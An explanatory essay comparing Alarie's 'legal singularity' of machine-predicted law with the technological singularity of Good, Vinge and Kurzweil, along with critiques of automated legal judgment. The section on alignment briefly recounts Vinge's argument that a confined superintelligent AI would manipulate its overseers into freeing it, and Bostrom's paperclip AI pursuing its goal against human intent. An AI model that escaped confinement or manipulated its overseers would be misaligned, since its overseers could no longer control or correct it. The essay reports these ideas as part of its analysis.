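# Benjamin Alarie's legal singularity and the technological singularity

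## The technological singularity, from I. J. Good to Ray Kurzweil

Benjamin Alarie is a tax scholar at the University of Toronto and the co-founder and chief executive of Blue J. The company sells AI tax research to more than 5,000 organisations, including Big Four accounting firms. In 2016 he predicted a "legal singularity", a state in which data and machine inference have practically eliminated uncertainty about what the law requires. Blue J grew out of his academic work on predicting legal outcomes by machine, so his interest in the prediction is both commercial and scholarly.

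Alarie took the name from the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans make further change too fast or too strange for humans to foresee or control. The word is older than that idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intelligence.

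Writers have since used "singularity" for at least three different arguments, which are easy to confuse. Lance Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, quotes the 2016 passage in which Alarie explains how he borrowed the term. Alarie credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising the technological singularity, then describes machines that build ever more capable machines until an explosion of intelligence escapes human control. I. J. Good made this argument forty years before Kurzweil's best-known book on the subject, and Kurzweil's own case rests mainly on a different one.

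### Three arguments under one name

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

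What he described is now called superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and building it is now a corporate goal. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes his firm as a superintelligence research company before anything else. Kolt also cites researchers who doubt that anyone can or should build it.

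Good moves quickly from the definition to the explosion. The definition guarantees a machine that designs better machines than humans do, but not that each new machine will improve on its designer by as much as the last one did, or as easily. If good ideas get harder to find at every step, the series could slow down even with no humans involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, accordingly treats Good's argument as a question about growth rates, asking how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to make more. Something outside the process could also stop it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Eliot quotes, calls such things "defeaters" and gives the examples of a nuclear war and a decision to prevent the research.

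Good thought the survival of humanity depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added a condition, which Vinge reproduces, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his reasoning about design did not depend on the date.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, was more interested in what people can know. He starts from evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations at much higher speeds would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and our expectations about the world would become useless. Vinge calls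 the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He first encountered the problem through science fiction, whose writers kept running into an "opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully.

AI was only one of his routes to that point. He listed four:

- computers that "awake" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
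- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

All but the last depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates on its steady progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also described a future in which it never came. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the world would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up. Experts disagreed widely about how far hardware had to go. At a workshop in 1992, most participants put hardware equal to the brain ten to forty years away, while a minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the machines of the day might fall short by ten orders of magnitude.

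Vinge is not quite consistent about what matters here. In one place he says the essence of the singularity is superhumanity, and in another he says it is the "intellectual runaway". Superhumanity could exist without a runaway, and a single mind far beyond ours would be enough to upset our forecasts even if it never improved itself. His conclusion also seems too strong for the analogy. A chess novice cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, and Vinge himself makes predictions about life after the singularity, for instance that its minds will copy and merge parts of themselves.

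Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) updates the forecast he made in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He relies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1880s, he tracks how much computing a constant dollar buys. He sees Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, as one stretch of a longer trend that he expects to outlast the transistor.

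Kurzweil's dates have hardly changed. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, meaning that its side of a text conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. He repeated the date in 2005 and again in 2024. He expects that people will begin to connect their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that the singularity will come around 2045, when those connections have multiplied human intelligence millions of times over. He therefore thinks "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt", whereas Vinge expects people to become unable to follow what is happening.

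Kurzweil's account of the 2030s includes self-improving AI, but his argument rests mainly on the falling price of computing. Its weak step is the move from cheaper computing to human-level AI. Computing is only an input, so one can accept every point on his graph and still doubt that human-level AI will follow by any particular date. Kurzweil responds that since 2005 AI has mastered Go, written essays and passed bar exams sooner than even experts had expected. This is fair evidence that more computing has made AI more capable, but much weaker evidence that brains and machines will merge, which his prediction for 2045 depends on.

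### When growth becomes infinite

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. Whether a growth process runs into one depends on how strongly the growth feeds on itself. Let I be the level of machine intelligence on some scale, I₀ its level at the start, t the time in years and k a constant. Steady exponential growth means that I rises at a rate proportional to its present level:

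dI/dt = kI, which gives I(t) = I₀e^(kt).

With k = 0.1 per year, I doubles about every 6.9 years forever, but it remains finite at every date.

Now suppose that more intelligence also raises the percentage rate of growth, so that a machine twice as intelligent improves at twice the percentage rate:

dI/dt = kI².

Dividing both sides by I² and integrating from time 0 gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = kt, and so

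I(t) = I₀/(1 − kI₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kI₀). With I₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, that happens in year 10. The two curves start at the same level and with the same slope:

| Year | I when dI/dt = kI | I when dI/dt = kI² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The difference arises because each doubling on the second curve takes half as long as the one before (5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

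Kurzweil's price curve is exponential. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every sixteen months, which makes k roughly 0.5 per year. If the rate held from 2023 until 2045, a dollar would then buy about 90,000 times as much computing as in 2023, which is still a finite increase. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that "exponential growth does not imply infinity" and that he uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor for a change people cannot yet comprehend.

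Good's explosion could have a singularity in the strict sense, but only if the returns are strong enough. In the equation dI/dt = kIᵖ, the exponent p represents the strength of those returns. Any p above 1 gives infinite growth at a finite date, though the date may be remote. With p = 1.1 and the same starting values, it is year 100 instead of year 10. With p below 1, the machines keep improving themselves, but at a falling percentage rate, and no explosion follows. Good gave no reason to prefer one value of p to another. Any real machine would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments before it became infinitely intelligent, and the equation would then stop describing it.

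### AI's part in building AI

AI laboratories now publish some evidence on how much of Good's loop is already running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. When Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, they recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. However, humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor with no human help. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, had some access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic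 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that 80% of the acceleration was tentatively due to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. An intelligence explosion would require the rate of improvement to keep rising as the models improve, not just to double once, and METR could say only that it saw no obvious bottleneck to this in the coming year. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives the naive extrapolation that superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds.

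### Alignment, rules and standards

Good's condition that the machine be docile is now the subject of a research field, AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Part of the difficulty is stating what people want, and part is getting a machine to pursue that rather than a near substitute. In the standard illustration, which Eliot retells from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people ask a very capable AI to make paperclips, and it turns all the Earth's productive capacity to making them. The machine may understand perfectly well what people meant, but nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care. This is a reply to some critics, who object that a superintelligent machine would hardly be so stupid.

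Vinge doubted that anyone could control such a machine. He thought locking it up would fail, and compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that also set them free. He thought building in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. This second argument assumes that obedience always reduces ability. If customers will pay more for a machine they can trust, competition favours the safer machines, at least for as long as customers are the ones choosing.

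Lawyers use the word "rule" more narrowly than Vinge does. A rule specifies in advance what the law requires. With a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, a driver can know before setting out that 110 is too fast. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves that judgment until afterwards. It can allow for fog or an empty road, but the driver may learn what it required only when a court decides. Rules therefore give people more certainty than standards, but they fit less well and produce some bad results in cases lawmakers did not foresee. Vinge's example of built-in rules is Isaac Asimov's Laws for his fictional robots. The most famous of them forbids a robot to harm a human being, which in the lawyer's sense is closer to a standard, because somebody still has to judge what counts as harm.

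## How Alarie adapted the idea to law, 2016 to 2023

Tax law is full of standards. For example, courts decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor by weighing a list of factors case by case, so advisers guess the next decision from past ones. In his 2016 article *The Path of the Law: Toward Legal Singularity*, Alarie predicted that machines would become so good at this guessing that hardly any uncertainty would remain.

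Alarie came to the idea through university administration. In an interview for EY's *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024), he recalled chairing a committee around 2012 that was overhauling Toronto's law degree for the first time in forty years. He reasoned that if the next overhaul was another forty years away, the new curriculum had to suit whatever law became in the meantime. Geoffrey Hinton was developing deep learning at the same university, which gave Alarie a good idea of how law might change.

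### The 2016 paper

Alarie borrowed his title from an 1897 essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, who defined "the law" as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Abdi Aidid, who later wrote a book with Alarie, told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that someone who says "I own a home" is predicting that a court would uphold their claim if anyone contested it. On this view, a machine that forecasts judgments does what lawyers have always done, except that it can process every past case on the subject.

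Alarie gave two reasons to expect better forecasts. Technological progress keeps producing more data, and methods of analysing data keep improving with greater computing power and advances in machine learning. In a passage that Eliot quotes, Alarie writes that the legal singularity will arrive when more data and better methods together "make legal uncertainty obsolete". People would still argue about what happened, but they would rarely argue about the legal consequences once they agreed on the facts.

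He expected tax law to go through three gradual transitions over the coming decades:

1. Standards that courts apply afterwards give way to systems of complex rules that taxpayers can query beforehand, which makes disputes easier to resolve and justice easier to get.
2. Today's unwieldy, uncoordinated tax systems become far more complex still, but distribute benefits and burdens precisely.
3. Tax law, along with every other area of law, becomes completely specified and stays more or less in "positive and normative equilibrium".

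"Positive" here means what the law is, and "normative" what it ought to be. In this equilibrium, neither the behaviour of the courts nor people's views about justice would give much reason to change the rules. The normative half resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches by revising general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

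More data and better inference clearly help build systems that taxpayers can query. They help less with redesigning the tax system, because a legislature has to want the redesign and agree on who should pay. They may not help at all with the final equilibrium, because two taxpayers who disagree about fairness could each bring their own principles and judgments into line, as Rawls describes, and still want different tax codes.

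### The 2023 book

Alarie says the article made some readers angry. He and Aidid then spent four years on a book meant to present the idea in its strongest form and answer the critics. Aidid had been a commercial litigator in New York and run legal research at Blue J before joining the Toronto law faculty. Their book, *The Legal Singularity*, came out in July 2023.

According to *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 1)*, a summary on Blue J's website, they define the legal singularity as a "stable and complete legal order" that can resolve practically all legal uncertainty in real time and on demand. They also use the term functional completeness. *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, Alschner's (2024) review of the book, quotes their explanation of the term: "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution". The word "just" adds a major requirement, because certainty does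 not guarantee justice. For example, a rule that the tax office wins every dispute would be unjust, but it would still remove all doubt about the outcome.

The 2016 paper required law to be complete but did not fully describe complete law. Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023), three Blue J colleagues writing in a tax journal, list the book's criteria. Complete law balances competing policy goals well, is defined well enough for people to apply it consistently, and is administered by officials with few mistakes.

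A complete body of law could still change. In the table of contents published by University of Toronto Press, one heading reads "Complete, as in No Gaps – Not Complete, as in Done". Citizens would still campaign to change the law and argue about what is just, and each change a legislature made would leave new gaps for the machines to fill. The slides for a 2023 talk by Aidid and Alarie, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, define the goal as "ongoing functional completeness". That goal is more modest than the 2016 prediction, in which law reached an equilibrium and stayed there.

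Complete law also doesn't have to be simple. Aidid told EY that complicated economies need complicated laws, and that simplifying a law can weaken it. He and Alarie want people to be able to find out what the law requires of them without having to master it. They call this "universal legal literacy", and Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 4)* lists it and complete law as the two conditions for the legal singularity.

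To make law more specific, Aidid and Alarie rely on an idea from *The Death of Rules and Standards*, a 2017 paper by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. A lawmaker states a goal, and a machine works out in advance what the goal requires in each situation. The result can be either a dynamic rule or a microdirective. A dynamic rule, such as a speed limit that drops when traffic is heavy, changes with conditions but applies to everyone alike. A microdirective is a machine-generated legal instruction fitted to one person's situation at one moment, so an experienced driver might get a higher limit than a beginner on the same road.

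In a tax example from Alarie and colleagues, a government wants to halve greenhouse gas emissions in ten years and offers tax credits to companies that cut theirs. As an illustration, steady progress would require a cut of about 6.7% a year. If companies managed only 3% in the first year, a dynamic rule could raise the requirement to about 7.1% for each of the other nine. As an example of a microdirective, they suggest tougher standards for companies with a higher market value. This is not very specific, since an ordinary statute can also treat large and small companies differently. A real microdirective would respond to the circumstances of one factory on one day.

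If this worked, lawmakers would no longer have to choose between the certainty of a rule and a standard's fit to the circumstances. A driver would know the speed limit before setting off, and the limit would already allow for fog. But she might not know tomorrow's limit. That hardly matters on a motorway, but a company planning a factory to last thirty years needs some idea of what the law will require in the future.

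### The two singularities side by side

The book's first chapter discusses a technological, an economic and a legal singularity. The economic version usually concerns work, as in Calum Chace's book *The Economic Singularity*, which is about the future of jobs. Alarie and Aidid's subject is law and its institutions. Aidid told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that the technological singularity is "much more of a totalizing event" than the legal one, and that he and Alarie were not really making predictions about the labour market, radiology or transport.

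Alarie described his idea in 2016 as "inspired by and different from" the technological singularity. The passage names Kurzweil but not Vinge, so any influence from Vinge is indirect. Alarie sets aside Good's argument and relies on one close to Kurzweil's. He told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that computing power doubles every couple of years, its cost falls, more legal information becomes digital and algorithms improve, until the cost of predicting legal outcomes "is going to essentially vanish". This argument has the same weak step as Kurzweil's forecast. Cheaper computing gives a model more power to analyse court decisions but does not increase the number of cases courts decide.

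| | Technological singularity | Legal singularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What grows | Machine intelligence | The share of legal questions with a clear answer |
| What drives it | Machines that design better machines (Good), or cheaper computing (Kurzweil) | More legal data, cheaper computing and better inference |
| Do machines improve themselves? | Yes, in Good's argument | They need not |
| Is superintelligence needed? | Yes | No |
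| Speed | A runaway (Vinge) or steady exponential growth (Kurzweil) | Gradual, over decades, with interruptions |
| End state | Change that people cannot foresee | Stable law that anyone can consult |
| Human control | Unlikely to last (Vinge), or kept by merging with machines (Kurzweil) | People review machine decisions, at least for a long time |

Alarie has sometimes made the legal version sound more like Good's. Blue J's *The lawyers catch 22* quotes him saying that law will finally be a "self-referential system that can generate its own answers upon demand". But a system does not get better at answering questions just by answering them, and doing so could even slow its improvement. Blue J's predictors learn from decided cases, so if good forecasts persuade people to settle, courts will decide fewer cases and the predictors will have less to learn from.

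Human control is also less secure than it appears in the table. Aidid and Alarie want people to audit machine-made decisions for a significant period, partly because they think only people can supply mercy and empathy. But Alschner notes that they also imagine replacing today's judiciary with a network of humans, AI-assisted humans and pure AI systems that would make millions of decisions. They discuss connecting judges' brains to computers, one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity and a central part of Kurzweil's account of it.

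Alarie's idea most resembles Vinge's in how it limits human understanding. Alarie wrote in 2016 that the perfected legal system would be "beyond the complete understanding of any person". Vinge thought people would lose the ability to predict what happens to them. Alarie's taxpayers could predict it very well by asking the system, but they could not follow everything that produced the answer. A taxpayer who suspected a mistake would find it hard to check without asking another machine.

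### Uncertainty can only fall to zero

The two ideas also differ mathematically. In the strongest version of Good's intelligence explosion, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas legal uncertainty can only fall, and no lower than zero.

Let U be the percentage of legal questions that have no clear answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose that better tools clear up a constant proportion k of the remaining uncertainty each year:

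dU/dt = −kU, which gives U(t) = U₀e^(−kt).

If U starts at 40% and k is 0.1 per year, then U is about 15% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2% after thirty. These numbers are invented, but other values would give a curve of the same shape. The curve approaches a limit, and each decade brings a smaller gain than the one before, so a mathematician would not call it a singularity.

Law also produces new uncertainty. Eliot quotes the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, who argued that rules "unravel" over time as they collect exceptions and ambiguities, so that law becomes less certain. Aidid and Alarie accept some of this, and point out that people change their behaviour to escape a law aimed at them. If new doubts add s percentage points a year, the equation becomes

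dU/dt = s − kU,

and U settles at s/k instead of zero. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, it stays at 10% however long the machines run. Eliot objected in 2020 that a legal singularity defined as absolute certainty might never arrive, because the smallest trace of doubt would prevent it. "Practically" in the 2023 definition takes care of a small remainder, though 10% of all legal questions would be hard to call small.

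### A forecast can end a dispute and leave the law uncertain

An example with invented numbers shows what prediction can do. A plaintiff claims $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000 whoever wins. The two sides agree on the facts but not on how the law applies to them. The plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 70%, so she expects $70,000 from a trial, minus her costs, and won't settle for less than $60,000. The defendant puts her chance at 40%, so he expects to lose $40,000 plus his own costs and won't offer more than $50,000. Because her minimum is higher than his maximum, they go to court.

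Now both consult a model they trust, and it gives her a 55% chance of winning. She will accept anything above $45,000 and he will pay anything up to $65,000, so they can settle between those figures. They could settle even if only one of them believed the model. If she came down to 55% while he stayed at 40%, she would accept $45,000 and he would pay up to $50,000.

In general, the parties can settle when the gap between their two estimates, multiplied by the size of the claim, is no more than the combined cost of a trial. Here the gap was worth $30,000 and the trial cost $20,000, so they could not settle. The uncertainty of the law does not affect this. If both sides estimate 55%, the case is close to a coin toss but they still settle, and the range of possible settlements is as wide as it is at 95%, where it runs from $85,000 to $105,000.

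Fewer trials would be a benefit, and prediction could achieve that without the legal singularity, but Aidid and Alarie promise more. Alschner distinguishes "soft" predictability, a best guess at what a court will do, from "hard" predictability, where the law is specified so fully that nothing is left to guess. The legal singularity requires the hard kind. Machine learning produces probabilities, so in Alschner's view it offers only a better version of the soft kind, which lawyers already sell. A 55% forecast is good enough for dividing up $100,000, but it is not much use to someone who wants to know beforehand whether a transaction is legal.

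Alschner thinks logic-based systems suit the goal better. These systems, including the "rules as code" that the Canadian government has tried, turn a statute into explicit steps and give definite answers. They are also laborious to write, and often impossible where the law is messy, which may be why the book has little on them. He adds that many of the book's examples involve predicting facts about the world rather than the law. Traffic data is plentiful and easy to observe, but data on legal disputes is scarce and often incomplete, so the success of a variable speed limit is weak evidence that a machine can tell what counts as reasonable care.

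A legislature could also turn soft predictability into hard predictability by giving the model's answer the force of law. Under a statute that made the plaintiff win whenever the model put her chances above 50%, she would collect the full $100,000 at 55% and nothing at 49%. The statute would be what made the result certain, and no improvement in forecasting could show that the statute was a good one.

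### How well Blue J's models predict

Alarie's evidence that prediction works comes largely from his own company, Blue J, whose predictors each deal with a single legal question. Alarie and colleagues write that a predictor takes the facts of a new case and returns either a category, such as "employee", or a probability. The one for classifying workers draws on hundreds of past court decisions. It estimates how likely each classification is and how much each factor matters, and it produces a legal explanation.

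Another model covers "innocent spouse" cases, in which a US taxpayer asks for relief from tax owed on a joint return, arguing that it would be inequitable to make them pay. This is a harder test because "inequitable" is one of the most open standards in tax law. Alarie and colleagues write that machines can use a dataset of all the available cases to extract the factors that matter to judges and predict later outcomes with confidence.

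Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, reports that the models Aidid and Alarie present for a third area, the economic substance doctrine, are more than 90% accurate. This doctrine denies tax benefits to transactions that achieve little apart from saving tax. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how often each side wins. If the government won 85% of these cases, a program that always picked the government would be right 85% of the time. Markou also points out that the models predict outcomes from past data, so the figure is weaker evidence about a tax scheme unlike any that courts have seen. At 90% accuracy, one forecast in ten is still wrong, so the models would help an adviser but would not make legal uncertainty obsolete.

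### Putting the intelligence back

Eliot thinks Alarie gave up too much when he left human-level AI out of the concept. Early critics of the legal singularity had pointed to the known faults of machine learning. Robert Weber, for example, warned that software trained on the legal system would build in its existing inequalities. Eliot replies that a human-level AI might notice such biases and correct for them. He also points out that Alarie had written of "dramatically improved" methods, so the faults of 2020's software were never a decisive objection to the idea.

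Eliot therefore ties the legal singularity to a seven-level scale of AI legal reasoning, which starts with no automation at level 0. At level 4 a machine handles a single field, such as family law, without human help, and the legal singularity begins there, one field at a time. At level 5 the machine handles all of law, and at level 6 it does so with superhuman intelligence. Eliot also says writers should state their assumptions on twelve dimensions, including pace, scope, explainability and human control. This would at least show when a critic has today's software in mind and a defender is imagining something much better.

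The proposal would make the legal singularity depend on a breakthrough that Alarie's version did not need. Eliot admits this, and reports that sceptics call it an "insert miracle here" argument. Human-level intelligence also does not prevent bias, as the record of human judges shows.

Neither Alarie's paper nor Eliot's scale had dealt with generative AI, and Alschner was surprised that the book still said so little about it in 2023. He thought it might do more for universal legal literacy than anything before it. Alarie and colleagues gave it much more weight that August. They noted that the 2016 paper had concentrated on predictors, and argued that language models could go further by drafting more specific legal rules as well as analysing old ones. Blue J had just released Ask Blue J, a chatbot that answers tax questions and attaches the documents behind each answer.

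## The dispute since 2020 over leaving legal judgment to machines

Aidid and Alarie don't want machines to replace judges, at least not soon. In the slides for their 2023 talk, they predict that judging "will become more normative and policy-oriented", so judges would spend more time on what the law ought to be. According to Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 6)*, they expect greater certainty to settle more disputes, leaving people the cases with the hardest questions of value.

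This is hard to reconcile with functional completeness, under which practically any legal question would have an immediate and just answer. If a machine can give that answer, it has already settled what is just, and the judge has no normative question left to decide. If judges still have hard questions of value to decide, then some legal questions still have no immediate answer. Even a few such questions would matter, because a ruling in one hard case can govern thousands of easy ones.

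Alarie's answer is a right of appeal. He told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that he feels more comfortable with pilots at the front of an aircraft, even though algorithms do much of the flying, and that he would want a human to check a machine's legal decision too. Aidid added that people might depart from the algorithm's answer because social attitudes were changing. However, people in court often disagree about what the outcome should be, while pilots and passengers agree about where the plane should land. Judges would also have to explain decisions that differed from the machine's predictions, but not decisions that matched them, which would give busy judges a reason to agree with the machine.

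### Weber's perfect predictor

Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, assumed for the sake of argument that the technology would work. He imagined software called Singulatim, from the Latin for "one by one", which forecasts how the law will treat any situation a user describes. An electricity company could use it to write the nuclear plant application most likely to win approval. A charity could use it to advise young black men in heavily policed neighbourhoods on how to limit their encounters with the legal system. Users could get an answer only by running the program, and nobody could inspect its reasoning.

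Weber accepts that Singulatim would make the legal system more efficient, but objects that it would weaken predictability and universality, two principles that protect people from arbitrary government. Singulatim is a perfect predictor, but Weber uses "predictability" in two senses. Weak-form predictability, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, lets people know how the law will apply to them so that they can plan. Strong-form predictability, which he traces to John Locke, also restrains the government, because people must be able to understand and challenge the law.

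A dictator who regularly published his whims as a code of law would provide weak-form predictability without the strong form. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Weber compares the weak form to the sharpness of a knife, which is equally useful for slicing a mango and for robbing someone. Singulatim would be as predictable as possible in this weak sense, but a citizen would struggle to challenge an answer that nobody could explain.

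The universality principle holds that law should apply to everyone in general terms. Weber traces this back to the seventeenth century, when defenders of the divine right of kings argued that monarchs made general laws only because they lacked the time and knowledge to write separate ones for each subject. Locke thought generality protected liberty. No king at the time could write a personal code for every subject, but microdirectives would come close to providing one for each person.

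Weber sees two threats to universality. The first is that Singulatim would build in existing inequalities. The second is that it would treat each person as a unique collection of data points, and he fears that the idea of rights held in common would eventually stop making sense. He considers the second problem deeper because it would matter even if the present system were fair.

Aidid and Alarie reply that the predictability Weber wants to protect has never existed. As Markou recounts, they cite research showing that citizens, jurors and even lawyers have trouble identifying the law. This answers the weak form well, and it partly answers the strong form, because people can't challenge a law they can't find. But people also need to know the reasons for the law, and a forecast gives them at best the reasons why a court would probably apply it.

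On universality, Aidid and Alarie point out that the law already treats people differently, for example through tax rules and the standards of care in negligence. They also use the legal scholar Angela Harris's work to argue that claims made for a whole community can depend on the silence of some groups within it. They suggest "particularistic equality" as a better aim. This only partly answers Weber's worry. Anyone can read in the statute why people in a tax bracket are treated differently, and everyone in the bracket can campaign together to change it, whereas someone with their own microdirective would have nobody to campaign with.

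Aidid and Alarie accept that algorithmic decision tools can perpetuate inequality, according to Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 9)*. But Aidid argues that software can also expose it. He told the podcast that people would be shocked if a wage predictor recommended paying women 78 cents for every dollar paid to men, although they live with a similar gap across society. Weber himself describes research by Daniel Chen on using machine learning to detect when irrelevant factors are likely to sway judges. But software can expose inequality only if someone makes the right comparison. Almost any auditor would think to compare men with women, but fewer would check whether a model was harsher on people who had moved house often.

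### Correcting old errors and meeting new facts

People hoped to calculate legal answers long before machine learning. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, trace this hope to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wanted people in a dispute to say "let us calculate" and see who was right. Leibniz thought that a few selected men could finish the system needed for this in five years, and that morality and metaphysics would take them only two.

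Deakin and Markou object that the legal singularity treats judgments as the output of fixed rules, isolated from society. Courts' power over people is legitimate only if courts follow procedures that society accepts. They quote the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that the law's demands must in the end face "moral scrutiny" however majestic the official system may be. They also quote Eugene Volokh, who thinks, by contrast, that if a system reliably writes opinions we find sound, we should accept it without asking how it produced them. Volokh has a point, since nobody inspects a human judge's brain either. But his test works only if readers can tell a sound opinion from a merely persuasive one, and there may be fewer such readers once machines write most of the opinions.

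Deakin and Markou (2022), in *Evolutionary Interpretation*, compare the development of law to backpropagation, in which a neural network measures the error in its prediction and works backwards through its internal settings, adjusting each one slightly. They think law develops over the long run in much the same way, as appeals and repeated litigation correct earlier mistakes. However, a judge in an individual case must also extend old words to new facts, such as when a test written for factory workers has to cover a driver who finds jobs through an app. They think machine learning is unlikely to capture this forward-looking reasoning well.

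Markou adds the computer scientist Reuben Binns's point that fresh data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". Suppose 400 decisions favour employers on some question and a supreme court then rejects the reasoning behind all of them. A lawyer will stop relying on the 400 cases, but a model retrained on all 401 will hardly change, because 400 of its examples still favour employers. Its engineers could delete the old cases, but they would first have to interpret the law to decide which ones the new ruling overturned.

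Deakin and Markou's 2022 argument has held up poorly as a forecast of what machines can do. They published it four months before ChatGPT appeared, and argued that machines lacked natural language's ability to extend to new situations. Language models now have a good deal of that ability, and they can read a new ruling and apply it at once, without retraining. The argument holds up better as a point about authority. When a court extends a category to new facts, it changes the law, and the losing side can usually appeal. A model may propose an equally clever extension, but the proposal has no legal force until someone with authority adopts it.

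Aidid and Alarie mainly reply that AI uses the "same building blocks as traditional legal reasoning", as Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)* puts it, meaning established rules and facts. They also think their critics are too comfortable with the law as it is. Markou reports that they object to Deakin and Markou's description of legal reasoning as experimentation, because the experiments are on somebody's "life, liberty or property". They cite studies of how US federal courts classify workers, which they read as evidence of predictable injustice, particularly to women and people of colour.

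### Where the discretion goes

In his June 2026 paper, Markou complains that this reply misreads the argument he made with Deakin. Aidid and Alarie group the two with critics such as Frank Pasquale, whom they read as claiming that legal reasoning has an essence numbers can't capture. Markou says that he and Deakin were describing how law works as a process. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw law as a system that continually produces itself, with each legal decision building on earlier ones. Unlike a weather forecaster, someone who forecasts a judgment can check the forecast only against the court's decision, which is itself part of the law. Markou therefore thinks it matters little that machines and lawyers start from the same rules and facts. He cares about how a legal system connects the rules to the facts and how people can get the results revised.

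Luhmann also distinguished expectations that people revise when events disappoint them from norms that they keep despite disappointment. If courts began to acquit most thieves, a good predictor would lower its estimate of the chance of conviction. Holmes defined law as a prophecy of what courts will do, so by his definition the law of theft would have changed. Most people would say that the courts were getting it wrong. A legal system needs some way to say that courts are wrong, and a forecast of their behaviour can't provide one.

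Markou's most practical claim is that automation moves discretion instead of removing it. Somebody has to choose which facts a system collects, which past cases it is trained on, what score triggers a refusal and how exceptions are handled. Aidid gave an example on the podcast, although he used it to show why humans should stay involved. He had heard of a state government that used nurses to decide which people with mobility problems should get a publicly funded support worker. To save money, it replaced the nurses with a questionnaire and an algorithm, so whoever wrote the questions was making decisions about applicants' entitlement without meeting them. One question was whether the applicant had foot pain, and some of the people who truthfully answered no were amputees or paralysed.

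An appeal that ran the same questionnaire again would reach the same answer, and Markou calls such an appeal "a loop". He proposes a right to review by a different system under a different institution. He also wants the public to be able to challenge the choice of facts and thresholds. A responsible person would intervene between the detection of a breach and the decision about it, and again between the decision and its enforcement. Alarie's human appeal would meet some of these demands, but not all of them if the reviewer saw only the facts the questionnaire had collected.

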